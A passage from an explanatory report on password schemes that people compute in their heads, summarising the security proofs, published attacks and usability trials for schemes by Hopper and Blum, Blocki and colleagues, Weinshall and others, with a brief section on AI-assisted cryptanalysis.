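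Hopper and Blum call this protection heuristic because they did not prove it. They estimate that the best attack would take 2⁸⁹ steps with 900 digits and 12 pairs, but that estimate comes from their analysis of independent random digits. In Protocol 2, three digits determine all the other digits in a square, and Hopper and Blum did not analyse such patterned challenges separately. The protection also ends after n(n − 1)/2 responses, which at six rounds per login is about 67,000 logins, far short of the goal of a million. Each login would require at least 576 additions, and the user would also need time to find the positions.

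### Pictures and a hidden lookup

Blocki and colleagues also avoid deliberate errors, but with much shorter challenges. Their 14-picture scheme, described earlier, belongs to a larger family. Write σ for the memorised mapping from n pictures to digits. A challenge lists ten pictures to choose from, then k₁ pictures whose digits select one of the ten, then k₂ pictures whose digits the person adds to the selected one. If xᵢ is the digit for picture i, then

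f(x) = xⱼ + (the sum of the last k₂ digits) mod 10, where j = (the sum of the k₁ digits before them) mod 10.

The 14-picture version is f(2,2), where k₁ and k₂ are both 2. In an example from the paper, picture 10 is a bolt of lightning with the digit 9 and picture 11 is a dog with the digit 3. The digits add up to 12, whose last digit is 2, so the person looks at picture 2, which has the digit 7. Pictures 12 and 13 have the digits 4 and 5. The response is 6, the last digit of 7 + 4 + 5 = 16.

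A challenge takes 2k₁ + 2k₂ + 1 mental steps, which is nine for both f(2,2) and f(1,3), the two versions the paper tests. For each account, the user's computer stores ten random challenges, and the ten responses form the password. The computer must show the right challenges but need not keep anything secret. The website keeps only a hash of the password, so a thief who steals its records does not get σ directly, whereas in Hopper and Blum's setting they would.

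Blocki and colleagues define security through a forgery game. The adversary receives m random challenges with their responses, then wins if it correctly answers all λ new random challenges. The scheme is secure if every polynomial-time adversary wins with probability at most δ, which can be close to 10^(−λ), the probability of winning by blind guessing.

The proof has two steps. First, anyone who can forge responses can also recover part of σ, because the digit for the last picture in a challenge is added to the rest. If two challenges differ only in their last picture, their responses differ by the difference between those two pictures' digits, so good predictions reveal the mapping. Second, Blocki and colleagues conjecture that recovering σ is infeasible. Recovering σ is a planted constraint satisfaction problem, in which each response is a constraint and the task is to find the hidden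 solution used to generate them.

The first step produces an algorithm much weaker than the adversary it starts from. For example, an adversary might answer ten challenges correctly as often as if it got each digit right 20% of the time instead of 10%. The theorem converts it into an algorithm that has at least a one in 6.4 million chance of finding a mapping that is correct for at least 11.25% of the pictures. With 100 pictures, a random mapping does that well about three times in ten. The theorem is informative for very large n, but it guarantees nothing useful for 100 pictures.

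### How many responses an efficient adversary needs

The conjecture puts the limit at about n^s responses, where

s(f) = min{r(f)/2, g(f) + 1}.

Resistance to statistical attacks is measured by r(f), the smallest number of inputs that an adversary must consider together to find any bias in the response. In f(2,2), knowing any two digits leaves all ten responses equally likely. But if the digits for pictures 0, 12 and 13 add up to a multiple of ten, the response is 0 in 19% of cases instead of 10%. This is because the lookup lands on picture 0 one time in ten, which makes the response 0, and in the remaining cases the response is still 0 one time in ten by chance. Three digits are therefore enough to reveal a bias, so r(f) is 3.

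The formal definition of r(f) uses Fourier analysis. For each possible response t, let Q(x) be 1 if f(x) = t and −1 otherwise, and write Q as a weighted sum of waves exp(−2πi(α·x)/10), where each α is a list of digits. Then r(f) is the smallest number of non-zero entries in any α that is not all zeros and whose wave appears in the sum for some t.

The number g(f) is the smallest number of inputs that an adversary must fix to make f linear, and it measures resistance to Gaussian elimination. In f(2,2), fixing the digits for pictures 10 and 11 reveals which picture the lookup selects, and the rest is addition, so g is 2.

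Claim 1 of the paper gives r = k₂ + 1 and g = min{k₁, 10} for the whole family. (The paper's introduction gives (k₂ + 1)/2 for r, but that is the value of r/2.)

| | f(2,2) | f(1,3) |
|---|---|---|
| r | 3 | 4 |
| g | 2 | 1 |
| s | min{1.5, 3} = 1.5 | min{2, 2} = 2 |
| n^s for 100 pictures | 1,000 responses | 10,000 responses |
| The same in ten-digit passwords | 100 | 1,000 |

The counting bound for 100 pictures is 100 responses, or ten passwords. If the conjecture held exactly at this size, f(2,2) would withstand the exposure of ten times as many responses, or 100 passwords, and f(1,3) a hundred times as many. Blocki (2014), in *Usable Human Authentication*, says that the constructions provably withstand an adversary who has seen about 100 ten-digit passwords, which matches the figure for f(2,2). The proofs cannot establish so exact a number because they leave constants and logarithmic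 factors unspecified.

### What the lower bound rules out

Blocki and colleagues proved part of the conjecture. They showed that any statistical algorithm needs on the order of n^(r/2) responses, up to logarithmic factors, to find a mapping noticeably closer to σ than a random one. A statistical algorithm computes some property of one random challenge and its response, then repeats this with fresh samples to find a pattern, without ever examining the equations as a system. Many standard techniques work this way, including local search, gradient methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering. The result extends earlier work by Feldman, Perkins and Vempala from bits to digits.

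The proved bound is a constant times (n/log n)^(r/2), which is much weaker than n^1.5 at n = 100. With a natural logarithm and a constant of 1, it gives about 100 responses for f(2,2), no more than the counting bound.

The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination because elimination combines equations exactly instead of averaging over them. For a function that adds seven digits, a statistical algorithm needs about n^3.5 responses, or ten million for 100 pictures, while elimination needs about 100. This is why s includes g. To use elimination on f(2,2), the adversary guesses the digits for a few pictures and waits for challenges in which those pictures control the lookup. Such challenges are rare, so the attack needs about n³ responses, compared with about n² for f(1,3).

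An adversary can reduce these numbers by guessing more digits. If it guesses the digits for √n pictures, it can break f(1,3) after about n^1.5 responses, in time proportional to 10^√n × n³. For 100 pictures this is about 1,000 responses and 10¹⁶ steps, which would take a laptop little more than a day at the speed Blum and Vempala assume. The same method needs about 10,000 responses to break f(2,2). Blocki and colleagues therefore suspect that f(2,2) is safer for up to 100 pictures, even though its s is lower.

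They also showed that the bounds are asymptotically tight. An appendix adapts an algorithm by Feldman and colleagues that arranges the responses in a large matrix and multiplies repeatedly until the secret stands out. It recovers σ from about n^((k₂+1)/2) responses, up to logarithmic factors. Elimination needs about n^(k₁+1). So for large n, better proofs could not raise the estimates much.

O'Donnell and Witmer, whose work Blocki and colleagues cite, studied a related function on bits, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄x₅ modulo 2. They found evidence that it resists a powerful family of optimisation methods as long as the adversary sees fewer than about n^1.5 outputs.

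### Solver tests and a public challenge

Since the theorems say little about 100 pictures, Blocki and colleagues also attacked their scheme with a constraint solver. It ran on a quad-core desktop processor with 4 GB of memory, for up to two and a half days per attempt. These are the times for f(2,2):

| Pictures | 100 responses | 300 responses | 1,000 responses | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
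| 26 | 40 minutes | 4.5 hours | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 30 | failed | 2.3 hours | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 50 | not tried | not tried | failed | 7 hours |
| 100 | not tried | not tried | not tried | failed |

They skipped any case that was harder than one the solver had already failed to solve. The results for f(1,3) were similar, with failures at the same points. A mapping of the 26 letters is too small, since the solver recovered one from 50 responses in less than a day.

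The failures are weaker evidence than the successes, because a general-purpose solver on one old computer may be the wrong tool. With 100 pictures, the solver had 10,000 responses, ten times the n^1.5 at which the matrix method should begin to work if the hidden constants are small.

Blocki and colleagues also published 18 challenges for other researchers, with 30, 50 or 100 pictures and between 50 and 1,000 responses. Guessing any one of a challenge's 20 ten-digit passwords wins $20. The 2016 version of the paper describes the challenges as unsolved after presentations at two conferences, although its table lists one of them, f(2,2) with 30 pictures and 300 responses, as broken by the solver. Nobody appears to have reported a solution to the other 17 since, but a $20 prize gives professional cryptanalysts little reason to try.

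### Assumptions behind the estimates

The estimates for the picture scheme assume that a computer draws σ uniformly at random and that the challenges are random. If an adversary controls the computer and chooses the challenges, a number of responses proportional to n may be enough to break the scheme. Hopper and Blum's first protocol also needs random errors, which people may not be able to produce.

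The asymptotic claims are the hardest to apply to real users. The conjecture applies only to n above some unknown threshold, and nobody has shown that 100 is above it. Rosenfeld notes that even an exponential-time attack may finish in seconds or minutes, because a person can handle only a small secret.

Larger parameters would give more margin. For a user whose computer records every keystroke for life, Blocki and colleagues suggest about a million one-time passwords per account and an s of at least 6. The smallest values that give such an s are k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 11. Each digit would then take 33 mental steps instead of nine, and a ten-digit password would take 330.

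### The hardness assumptions in 2026

No public work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have lowered the estimates for parity with noise or for the picture scheme. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (September 2026) still starts from the algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman and gives the same running time for it. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (2026) cites a new attack by Agrawal, Bagchi and Kumar on sparse LPN, a variant of parity with noise. Each equation in sparse LPN involves only a few secret bits, much as each picture challenge involves only a few pictures. The attack is spectral, the same general type as the matrix method already included in the estimates for the picture scheme.

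AI systems have found attacks on other kinds of cryptography. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recovered keys for a small test version of HAWK, a signature scheme, in under four hours on a 96-core server. It also sped up an attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher at least 200-fold, though the attack remains impractical. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a later Claude model found new quantum methods for attacking the encryption and signature standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rest on lattice problems, which are related to LPN but use larger numbers and different errors. The new attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

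*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) is the work most similar to an audit of human-computable schemes. Naskrecki used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptography. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or did not meet their claims, and each failure was one level above the hard problem its construction relied on. The schemes for people have gaps at the same level, such as Protocol 1's pass mark and a reduction that guarantees nothing at 100 pictures, and an adversary could exploit such a gap without solving LPN.

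OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in December 2026 that unreleased models had found further cryptographic weaknesses. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the companies did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the findings are relevant to parity with noise.

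## What happened when analysts attacked published schemes

Many published schemes have no proof like those of Hopper and Blum or Blocki and colleagues. The main evidence about these schemes comes from analysts who took the observer's place and counted the rounds they needed to recover the secret.

Some designs fail because each response reveals part of the secret. Suppose a person memorises 24 digits, and at each login the verifier asks for six of them, at random positions. In *Can “Something You Know” Be Saved?*, Coskun and Herley calculated that after eight logins an observer has a 90% chance of knowing any given digit. The observer can then answer the next challenge 53% of the time, or about 90% of the time with three attempts. In a design by Pering and colleagues, users upload their own photographs and pick out their own from each set of four. A login takes ten rounds, so each observed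 login reveals ten of their photographs. Other designers tried to avoid revealing parts of the secret by having the person compute a response from it.

### Matsumoto and Imai's scheme

Matsumoto and Imai called their 1991 scheme "simple but powerful". Wang, Hwang and Tsai presented an analysis of it at the Eurocrypt conference in 1995. The journal version, *On the Matsumoto and Imai human identification scheme*, discusses several attacks and proposes a modified scheme to avoid them.

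The modification did not make the secret last much longer. Golle and Wagner wrote in *Cryptanalysis of a Cognitive Authentication Scheme* (2007) that both versions allow only a small number of secure logins. Once an observer has seen a number of logins proportional to the size of the secret, a computer can find the secret in polynomial time. Hopper and Blum had reached a similar conclusion in 2001. The counting bound is also proportional to the size of the secret, so the mental work gave the user little protection beyond that bound.

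### Weinshall's path through a panel of pictures

Weinshall's scheme of 2006 asks the user to memorise a set of pictures and trace a path through a panel. The user starts at the top left, moves down from a picture that belongs to the secret set, and moves right from any other picture. When the path leaves the panel, the user types the number at that exit. In this small example, the secret pictures are in bold:

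| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Exit on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | boat | **tree** | shoe | 2 |
| lamp | **dog** | kite | cup | 3 |
| bell | fish | **moon** | drum | 0 |
| Exit below: 1 | Exit below: 0 | Exit below: 3 | Exit below: 1 | |

The path goes down from the cat, right from the lamp, down from the dog, right from the fish and down from the moon. It leaves the panel at the bottom of the third column, so the response is 3. The tree is also a secret picture, but the path never reaches it.

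The full scheme has 80 pictures in eight rows of ten, and the user memorises 30 of them. The exits are numbered 0 to 3 and a login takes 11 rounds, so a random guess succeeds about once in 4.2 million attempts. In *Cognitive authentication schemes safe against spyware (short paper)*, Weinshall (2006) described the protocols as safe against eavesdropping "under the considered brute-force attack". There are about 9 × 10²¹ ways to choose 30 pictures from 80, too many to test one by one.

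An observer can see the panel and the response, so each round gives conditions that the secret must satisfy, and the observer can solve for the secret instead of testing every possible set of pictures. In the example, the path must have ended at one of the two exits marked 3, which rules out every set that leads anywhere else. Golle and Wagner gave these conditions to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Each picture was one unknown, true if it belonged to the secret set and false if it did not. From 60 rounds, or about six logins, the solver found the secret in 102 seconds on a desktop computer. With 100 rounds, it took seven seconds.

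Any attack needs at least 37 rounds to identify the secret, because the secret has about 73 bits and each response reveals at most two. With fewer than 60 rounds, the solver tended to find several sets of pictures that fitted the observed responses.

In Weinshall's simpler version, the user's secret is 60 pictures out of 240. Each round shows a list of 20 pictures, each marked 0 or 1. The user finds the first and last secret pictures in the list and answers 0 if their marks match and 1 if they differ. A login takes 22 rounds. Golle and Wagner recovered the secret in under a second from 250 rounds, or about 12 logins. By the counting bound, identifying such a secret from yes-or-no answers takes at least about 191 rounds, or nine logins. Breaking a variant in which the user reports the majority among the marks on the first, second and last secret pictures took 400 rounds, or about 19 logins.

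A natural response would be to use more pictures. Golle and Wagner also tested larger versions:

| Version | Pictures | Secret pictures | Rounds observed | Solver time | Logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 80 | 30 | 60 | 102 seconds | 6 |
| Panel | 120 | 45 | 500 | 45 seconds | 46 |
| List, first and last | 240 | 60 | 250 | under 1 second | 12 |
| List, first and last | 600 | 150 | 800 | 2.6 seconds | 37 |

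Golle and Wagner accepted that a large enough version would defeat the solver, but argued that the user's memory would fail first. The table supports this most strongly for the list version, where a user who memorised 150 pictures would still lose the secret within 37 logins. The evidence for the panel version is weaker, because they did not report whether fewer than 500 rounds would be enough to find 45 secret pictures. Their results therefore do not show how quickly protection grows with the size of the secret. Weinshall does not appear to have published a reply.

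### Responses that use little of the secret

Coskun and Herley were dissatisfied with this pattern of proposals and rebuttals because, they wrote, breaking a scheme seldom shows whether that scheme was flawed or every such scheme must fail. They looked for a common cause and found that each response uses only a small part of the secret.

If a response uses only a few bits of the secret, a wrong candidate that is nearly right will usually give the same response as the true secret. An observer can then tell when a candidate is close and improve it step by step. Asghar and Kaafar (2015), in *When are Identification Protocols with Sparse Challenges Safe?*, give a formula for this effect. If the secret has η bits, each response uses u of them and there are R possible responses, a candidate with i wrong bits gives the right response with probability

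pᵢ = aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)/R, where aᵢ = C(η − i, u) / C(η, u).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first term, aᵢ, is the chance that the response uses none of the wrong bits. The second is the chance of a lucky match when it uses at least one. For a secret of 80 bits and four possible responses, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Wrong bits in the candidate | Response uses 5 bits | Response uses 15 bits |
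|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 86% |
| 10 | 63% | 33% |
| 40 | 27% | 25% |

A random candidate has about 40 wrong bits and is right about a quarter of the time. A candidate with ten wrong bits is easy to tell from a random one when responses use five bits, but much harder when they use 15, so the observer needs many more rounds.

Coskun and Herley had not given designers a way to calculate how many rounds are safe. Asghar and Kaafar derived an estimate of that number and tested it by simulation, with 25 attempts at each setting. They started every attempt from a candidate at a known distance from the secret, so the attacker could skip most of the search. For secrets of 80 bits, with 10 or 15 bits used in each response, every attempt failed when the observer had seen no more rounds than the estimate allowed. With 15 bits, they extended the test to 60,000 rounds. They considered schemes that use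 about ten bits or fewer per response insecure, and suggested that larger numbers might suit small devices if people found them too difficult.

These estimates apply to only one attack. In the simulations, each response was a random number, so there was no rule for a solver to use. A real schema has a rule that a person can follow. The possible paths through Weinshall's panel average about 15 pictures, but the solver still needed only 60 rounds because it could use the rule.

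### Undercover and the information in a challenge

The attacks described so far compare challenges with responses. Sasamoto, Christin and Hayashi designed a scheme in which an observer learns nothing from the visible response. The user memorises five pictures out of 28. Each round shows four pictures and a symbol for "none", and the user looks for one of their own. The user also feels a hidden signal by touch, which determines how they convert the picture's position into the position they report. *Undercover* (2008) describes a trial with 38 participants and calls the scheme resilient to most observation attacks.

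In 2012, Yan, Han and colleagues showed in *On Limitations of Designing Leakage-Resilient Password Systems* that an observer could work out an Undercover user's secret without using the responses. Undercover never shows two of the user's pictures in the same round. If a cat and a boat appear together, at most one of them belongs to the secret, so the observer can cross out every set that contains both. The first round reduces the 98,280 possible sets of five pictures to 85,008. Fewer than ten sets remained after about 44 rounds, and only the true set remained after an average of 53 rounds, or six sessions. Another group found the same flaw independently.

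A larger secret alone would not have fixed this weakness, because the observer can also count how often each pair of pictures appears together. After enough rounds, the only pairs that have never appeared are those in which both pictures are secret. This attack took longer, 173 rounds or 20 sessions, but it does not require a list of every possible secret.

A challenge can leak in this way whenever the verifier uses the secret to construct it. The random digits in the toy scheme reveal nothing until the customer responds. But Undercover's verifier must use the secret to keep the user's pictures apart, and an observer can notice that separation.

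Yan and colleagues got all their results from simulations. They drew a secret at random, generated challenges and error-free responses, and averaged over 20 runs. To compare schemes fairly, they gave each session enough rounds to keep a guesser's chance of success at about one in a million. Real users make mistakes, which would slow an attack that discards every candidate with a single mismatch. They also choose predictably, which can speed up an attack.

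### Convex Hull Click

Convex Hull Click hides the secret inside an area of the screen. The user memorises five icons out of 112, and each round shows about 83. The user finds their own icons, imagines a band stretched around them, and clicks anywhere inside its outline (the convex hull) without touching the icons themselves.

An observer learns from each click that the secret icons on the screen surround that point. Many other sets of icons also surround it, but the next round rearranges the screen, and most of those sets don't surround the next click. There are only 134 million possible secrets, so a computer can check them all. Yan and colleagues needed 12 rounds on average, or two sessions, to find the secret. From this result, they estimated that a guesser passes a round about 22% of the time.

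This scheme's challenges also leak information about the secret. The scheme works only if enough of the user's icons are on the screen, so over many rounds those icons appear more often than the others. An attack based on this imbalance took about 18 rounds, which is also two sessions.

Asghar, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Cryptanalysis of the Convex Hull Click Human Identification Protocol*, had already found two attacks that recovered the secret after a handful of sessions, with much less work than checking every candidate. Larger parameters can protect against one attack, but the other still succeeds with non-negligible probability even when the parameters are too large for people to use. This matters more than a break at the recommended settings because it shows that increasing the parameters doesn't fix the protocol.

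### A predicate scheme that uses its secret in small pieces

Bai and colleagues' Predicate-based Authentication Service (2008) has a larger secret. In its standard form, the user memorises two pairs, each a grid position and a word, such as row 2, column 3 and STONE. At the start of a login, the verifier gives a number that selects one letter from each word. If the number is 7, the user counts through STONE, returns to the beginning and stops at T.

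In each round, the user looks at the two secret positions in a set of letter grids and notes whether the selected letter is present in each. The pattern of yeses and noes determines an entry in another table, which the user types. Several patterns lead to the same entry, which should prevent an observer from deducing the pattern from the entry.

But once the user has selected the letters, the rest of the login doesn't depend on the words. With 25 positions and 26 letters, there are 650 possible pairs of a position and a letter, so two pairs have 422,500 possibilities. Yan and colleagues narrowed these to one after an average of 9.4 rounds, within a single ten-round session. The positions stay the same at the next login, so the observer then has to find only two letters, with 676 possibilities. After a few more logins, the observer knows the complete words.

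### Counting icons, and the trouble with repairs

Of the schemes Yan and colleagues broke, Li and Shum's SecHCI (2005) lasted longest. The user memorises 14 of 140 icons. Each round shows 30 icons, and the user counts their own among them and divides the count by four. They answer 0 if the remainder is 0 or 1, and 1 if it is 2 or 3.

Li and Shum chose the challenges so that every icon appears equally often with each response. An observer therefore learns nothing by counting single icons, and there are too many possible secrets to list. Pairs of icons are not balanced this way. When the response is 0, the screen contains on average 0.6 more pairs of secret icons than it would if the icons were ordinary ones, and when the response is 1 it contains 0.6 fewer. An observer who counts pairs can detect this small difference. Yan and colleagues recovered 90% of the secret after 540 sessions and all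 of it after about 14,200 rounds, or 711 sessions, which is almost two years at one login a day.

Having the user report only whether the count is odd or even would remove the imbalance between pairs, but this parity response would expose the secret to Gaussian elimination, which Li and Shum had chosen their more awkward rule to prevent. To use parity safely, the user would have to add deliberate errors, as in Hopper and Blum's Protocol 1.

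Elimination has also broken schemes that did not look like sets of equations. Lei and colleagues' Virtual Password asks the user to combine a fixed password with a challenge by modular arithmetic. Coskun and Herley broke it by searching through candidates, and other analysts later broke it by elimination. *On the Linearization of Human Identification Protocols* (Asghar, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2015) rewrites two protocols as linear equations in modular arithmetic, although their designers had tried to avoid such equations. This set the first known limit on how many times a user of either protocol can log in before needing a new secret.

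### Five design principles

Yan and colleagues drew five principles from their attacks. They consider them necessary for any scheme that has to resist an observer without a trusted device:

1. The secret should come from a set too large for an adversary to list. Undercover and Convex Hull Click do not meet this condition.
2. The part of the secret used in a single round should also come from a set too large to list. The predicate scheme fails here.
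3. The items in a challenge should be as close to uniformly distributed as possible. The verifier should be able to generate a challenge without knowing the secret. If the schema needs some of the user's items on the screen, the challenge should show every item.
4. If an adversary can list all the ways in which a user might have reached a response, no item should affect the response differently from any other. Schemas that depend on order or on numbers attached to the items usually break this rule. Counting one's own items satisfies it.
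5. Small groups of items, such as pairs, should appear about equally often with each response. SecHCI balances single icons but not pairs.

Their example for the fourth principle is Weinshall's panel, where the picture at the top left affects every path but a picture in the far corner seldom matters. An observer can therefore estimate how likely each picture on a possible path is to be secret, and add up the evidence over many rounds. This attack needed 641 rounds, or 65 sessions of ten rounds, whereas Golle and Wagner's solver had needed about six logins. The simpler list version breaks the third principle, because each list shows only some of the pictures but must include enough of the user's own. An attack that exploits this imbalance needed 2,087 rounds, or 105 sessions, compared with about 12 logins for the solver. Anyone who knew only the statistical attacks would therefore have expected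 either secret to last about ten times as long as it does against the solver.

The fifth principle sets a limit on the adversary's resources. An observer who could keep a count for every possible secret would always find the true one eventually, even if the user made deliberate errors. A computer can easily keep a count for each of SecHCI's 9,730 pairs of icons, but there are about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of 14. Under the principle, designers should hide the differences in groups small enough to count. For schemes that report a count modulo some number, Yan and colleagues found that only odd-or-even responses are safe in this respect. Each response then has two possible values, and a login needs at least 20 rounds.

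### The schemes that survived

Yan and colleagues compared the demands on users of seven schemes. Only two of the seven met all five principles: Hopper and Blum's scheme based on parity with noise, and the protocol that Asghar and colleagues published in 2010 alongside their baby-step giant-step attack. Yan and colleagues described both as immune to their brute-force and statistical attacks in practical settings. These two schemes also required the most mental work of the seven.

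That immunity covers only the attacks they considered. For the comparison, they gave Hopper and Blum's scheme 15 secret positions out of 200, instead of the 19 out of 1,000 in the original estimate. At that size, the meet-in-the-middle attack has to search about 5.5 × 10¹³ half-sized sets, compared with 2.6 × 10²³ at the original size. A well-equipped adversary might therefore be able to find the secret even when the scheme satisfies every principle. Yan and colleagues also warned that somebody might find a more efficient attack on the 2010 protocol.

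Whether a scheme survives also depends on how hard people have tried to break it. SecHCI was public for seven years before Yan and colleagues reported that pairs of icons revealed its secret, and the two protocols in the 2015 linearisation paper had no known limit until somebody looked for one. There appears to be no public attack from 2025 or 2026 on either of the surviving schemes. Naskrecki's search for flaws with AI agents suggests that a systematic attempt is now practical, but nobody seems to have published one for schemes that people compute in their heads.

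The breaks are firmer evidence, though each applies to a particular scheme and size of secret. Coskun and Herley meant their negative conclusion about shared secrets to apply to every usable scheme. Yan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion but objected that people can search a picture for several things at once, whereas Coskun and Herley had assumed that a person must make many yes-or-no decisions one after another. If so, a person might be able to use more of the secret in each response than Coskun and Herley allowed, but finding out how much more would take experiments with people.

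## Trials of whether people can do the mental work

The schemes that withstand the most observation require the most mental work, but few people have tried them under controlled conditions. The most detailed trial tested two of the simplest schemas.

### A month with two simple schemas

In *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords*, Samadi, Vempala and Kalai (2018) taught two letter-substitution schemas to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In the random-letter schema, the user memorises a random consonant for each of the first 20 letters of the alphabet and skips the other six. To remember that A becomes Q, they think of a word that starts with A and has Q as its next consonant, such as "aqua".

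In the three-word schema, the user replaces each letter of a website's name with the consonant that follows it in three memorised words. With "adjust flight computer", A becomes D and M becomes P. Any letter missing from the words becomes a fixed "wild card" letter. In both schemas, every password ends with the same three characters, such as B7!, to satisfy websites' rules.

The workers watched short videos, memorised a secret and then practised on 15 invented website names, such as "kite" and "pillow". Samadi and colleagues tested them again after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 to 35 days. Each test used four names and allowed three tries at each password.

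| | Random-letter | Three-word |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to learn the schema and memorise the secret | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Median time for 15 practice logins | 6 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
| Median time per character, all logins | 2.9 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Correct within three tries | 98% | 91% |
| Workers who started | 32 | 34 |
| Workers who took the last test | 12 | 14 |

Blum and Vempala had set a target of 30 seconds for a ten-character password. At these median speeds, the random-letter schema takes 29 seconds and the three-word schema takes 32.

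The abstract's figure of under 20 seconds for an eight-character password comes from the random-letter group's last five practice logins, on the day they learned the schema. At the median speed for all logins, the same password takes about 23 seconds. Three of its eight characters are the fixed ending, which needs no lookup, so each letter of the website's name probably takes longer than the average per character. The later tests were also easier than a series of new websites would have been, because about three-quarters of the names came from the practice list and some workers may have remembered the finished passwords.

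About 60% of the workers dropped out, so Samadi and colleagues treat their statistics as representative only of those who stayed. The workers who stayed may have found the schemas easier than those who left.

### The reminder button

At every login, workers could press a button to display their secret without penalty. Samadi and colleagues provided the button because workers hoping for a bonus or future work might otherwise have kept a written copy and concealed it. The experimenters could also count how often each worker pressed it.

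The success rates of 98% and 91% therefore come from people who could look up their secret at any time. They show that people can follow the rules accurately, but not that people remember the secret.

In the last test, only three of the 12 remaining random-letter users and six of the 14 remaining three-word users never pressed the button. They made up 9% and 18% of the workers who had started in their respective groups, and Samadi and colleagues offer these percentages as lower bounds on the share of people who could use the schemas. The true share may be much higher, since people leave online studies for many reasons and may press a button they don't need when there is no penalty. But the lower bounds hold only if none of the nine relied on their own notes, and 6% of participants admitted to writing information down.

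On day 4, the workers had to type out their secret, which tested memory more directly. In the three-word group, 70% remembered all three words. In the random-letter group, only 31% remembered at least 18 of their 20 letters, though 78% remembered at least 12. If all letters were equally common, someone who knew 12 could complete a name with five different letters about 5% of the time, and someone who knew 18 could do so about 55% of the time. The three words were easier to remember, but an adversary needs to see fewer passwords to break the three-word schema.

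### Stronger schemes and their first users

Hopper and Blum tested the decimal version of Protocol 1 by connecting it to a Coke machine in their department's lounge. Anyone who logged in successfully got a free drink. The secret was 15 positions in a challenge of 200 digits, and a login took seven rounds. In one week, 54 users made 195 attempts, of which 155 (79%) succeeded. A successful login took 166 seconds on average, about 24 seconds per round.

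Hopper and Blum presented the trial's results as evidence that about one person in ten could carry out the protocol in 160 seconds, with a failure rate below 25%. The trial could not establish that share, because the users were volunteers from a computer science department. Hopper and Blum concluded only that the claim holds for some share of the population. The 160-second limit is also optimistic, since the average successful login took longer.

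The failure rate of 21% is surprisingly low, because the protocol's deliberate errors alone should have made about 22% of the logins fail. Either the users made almost no accidental mistakes in well over a thousand rounds, or they left out some of the deliberate errors. Leaving them out would have made it easier to win a drink, but also for an observer to find the secret. Yan and colleagues suspect that the users also read their secret positions from a note, since nothing in the paper shows that they had to recall the positions from memory.

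For the picture scheme, Blocki and colleagues report results only for Blocki himself. He memorised digits for 100 pictures in about two hours. After some practice, he could answer a challenge in 7.5 seconds, so a ten-digit password would take him 75 seconds. They conjecture that other people with a moderate mathematical background could do about as well after training, and cite a video of young children doing rapid mental arithmetic. They give no error rate. Even at Blocki's speed, the version meant to withstand a lifetime of recorded keystrokes would take about four and a half minutes per password.

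Weinshall's picture schemes require people to recognise their secret instead of recalling it. Weinshall reported that users could log in successfully and retain the secret for up to a year with relatively little loss. They first needed training to become familiar with the pictures, and logging in could take much longer than with other methods. Later papers give different login times. Yan and colleagues give 20 seconds per round for the panel version, or 220 seconds for 11 rounds, while Chauhan and colleagues give 120 seconds for 11 rounds.

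### Adding up mental operations

Because these trials used different numbers of rounds and different training, their results are hard to compare. Yan and colleagues instead estimated how long seven schemes should take, using reaction times from psychology experiments. They divided each round into basic mental operations and added up the average times:

- Recognising whether an item belongs to a memorised set of k items takes 0.3964 + 0.0383k seconds. A person can check up to four items at once.
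- Recalling an item from a cue takes longer. The second term of the formula is multiplied by 1.969, and by a further 1.317 if the person must also recall the item's position.
- Finding one target among w items on a screen takes 0.583 + 0.0529w seconds.
- A small addition takes 0.773 seconds, and counting one more item takes 0.738.

For Protocol 1 with 15 secret positions and yes-or-no answers, each recall takes about 1.9 seconds, so recalling all 15 positions takes about 28. Counting the ones and deciding whether the total is odd or even adds 5.5 seconds. A round therefore takes about 33 seconds, and a login of 20 rounds takes 11 minutes. (The paper's calculations use 0.3694 instead of 0.3964, apparently because somebody swapped two digits, but this changes a round by less than half a second.)

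Yan and colleagues also scored how hard each secret is to memorise. They divided the number of secret items by the proportion that people remembered in an experiment with a fixed study time. That proportion was 84.8% for recognition and 29.6% for recall. A higher score means a harder secret.

| Scheme | Rounds | Measured time per round | Estimated time per round | Estimated time per login | Memory score |
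|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol 1 (Hopper and Blum) | 20 | 23.7 s | 33.4 s | 668 s | 51 |
| Asghar, Pieprzyk and Wang's protocol | 6 | no trial | 57.9 s | 348 s | 54 |
| Weinshall's panel | 10 | 20.0 s | 22.1 s | 221 s | 35 |
| SecHCI | 20 | 9.0 s | 10.6 s | 213 s | 17 |
| Weinshall's list | 20 | 5.0 s | 6.1 s | 121 s | 71 |
| Convex Hull Click | 10 | 11.0 s | 9.3 s | 93 s | 17 |
| Predicate scheme | 10 | 8.4 s | 6.8 s | 68 s | 14 |

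For the last five schemes, the estimates are within about a fifth of the measured times, which is good agreement for a method that doesn't involve observing anyone using the schemes. Yan and colleagues acknowledge its main weakness, which is that it leaves out errors, so a scheme that people get wrong half the time can look as good as one they always get right. They rank the schemes by multiplying the time and memory scores, but accept that there may be a better way to combine them.

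### Does a secure scheme need a trusted device?

Only the two slowest schemes in the table satisfied all five of Yan and colleagues' security principles. Yan and colleagues concluded that an unaided person may be unable to use a secure scheme in practice, and that designers will have to include a trusted device.

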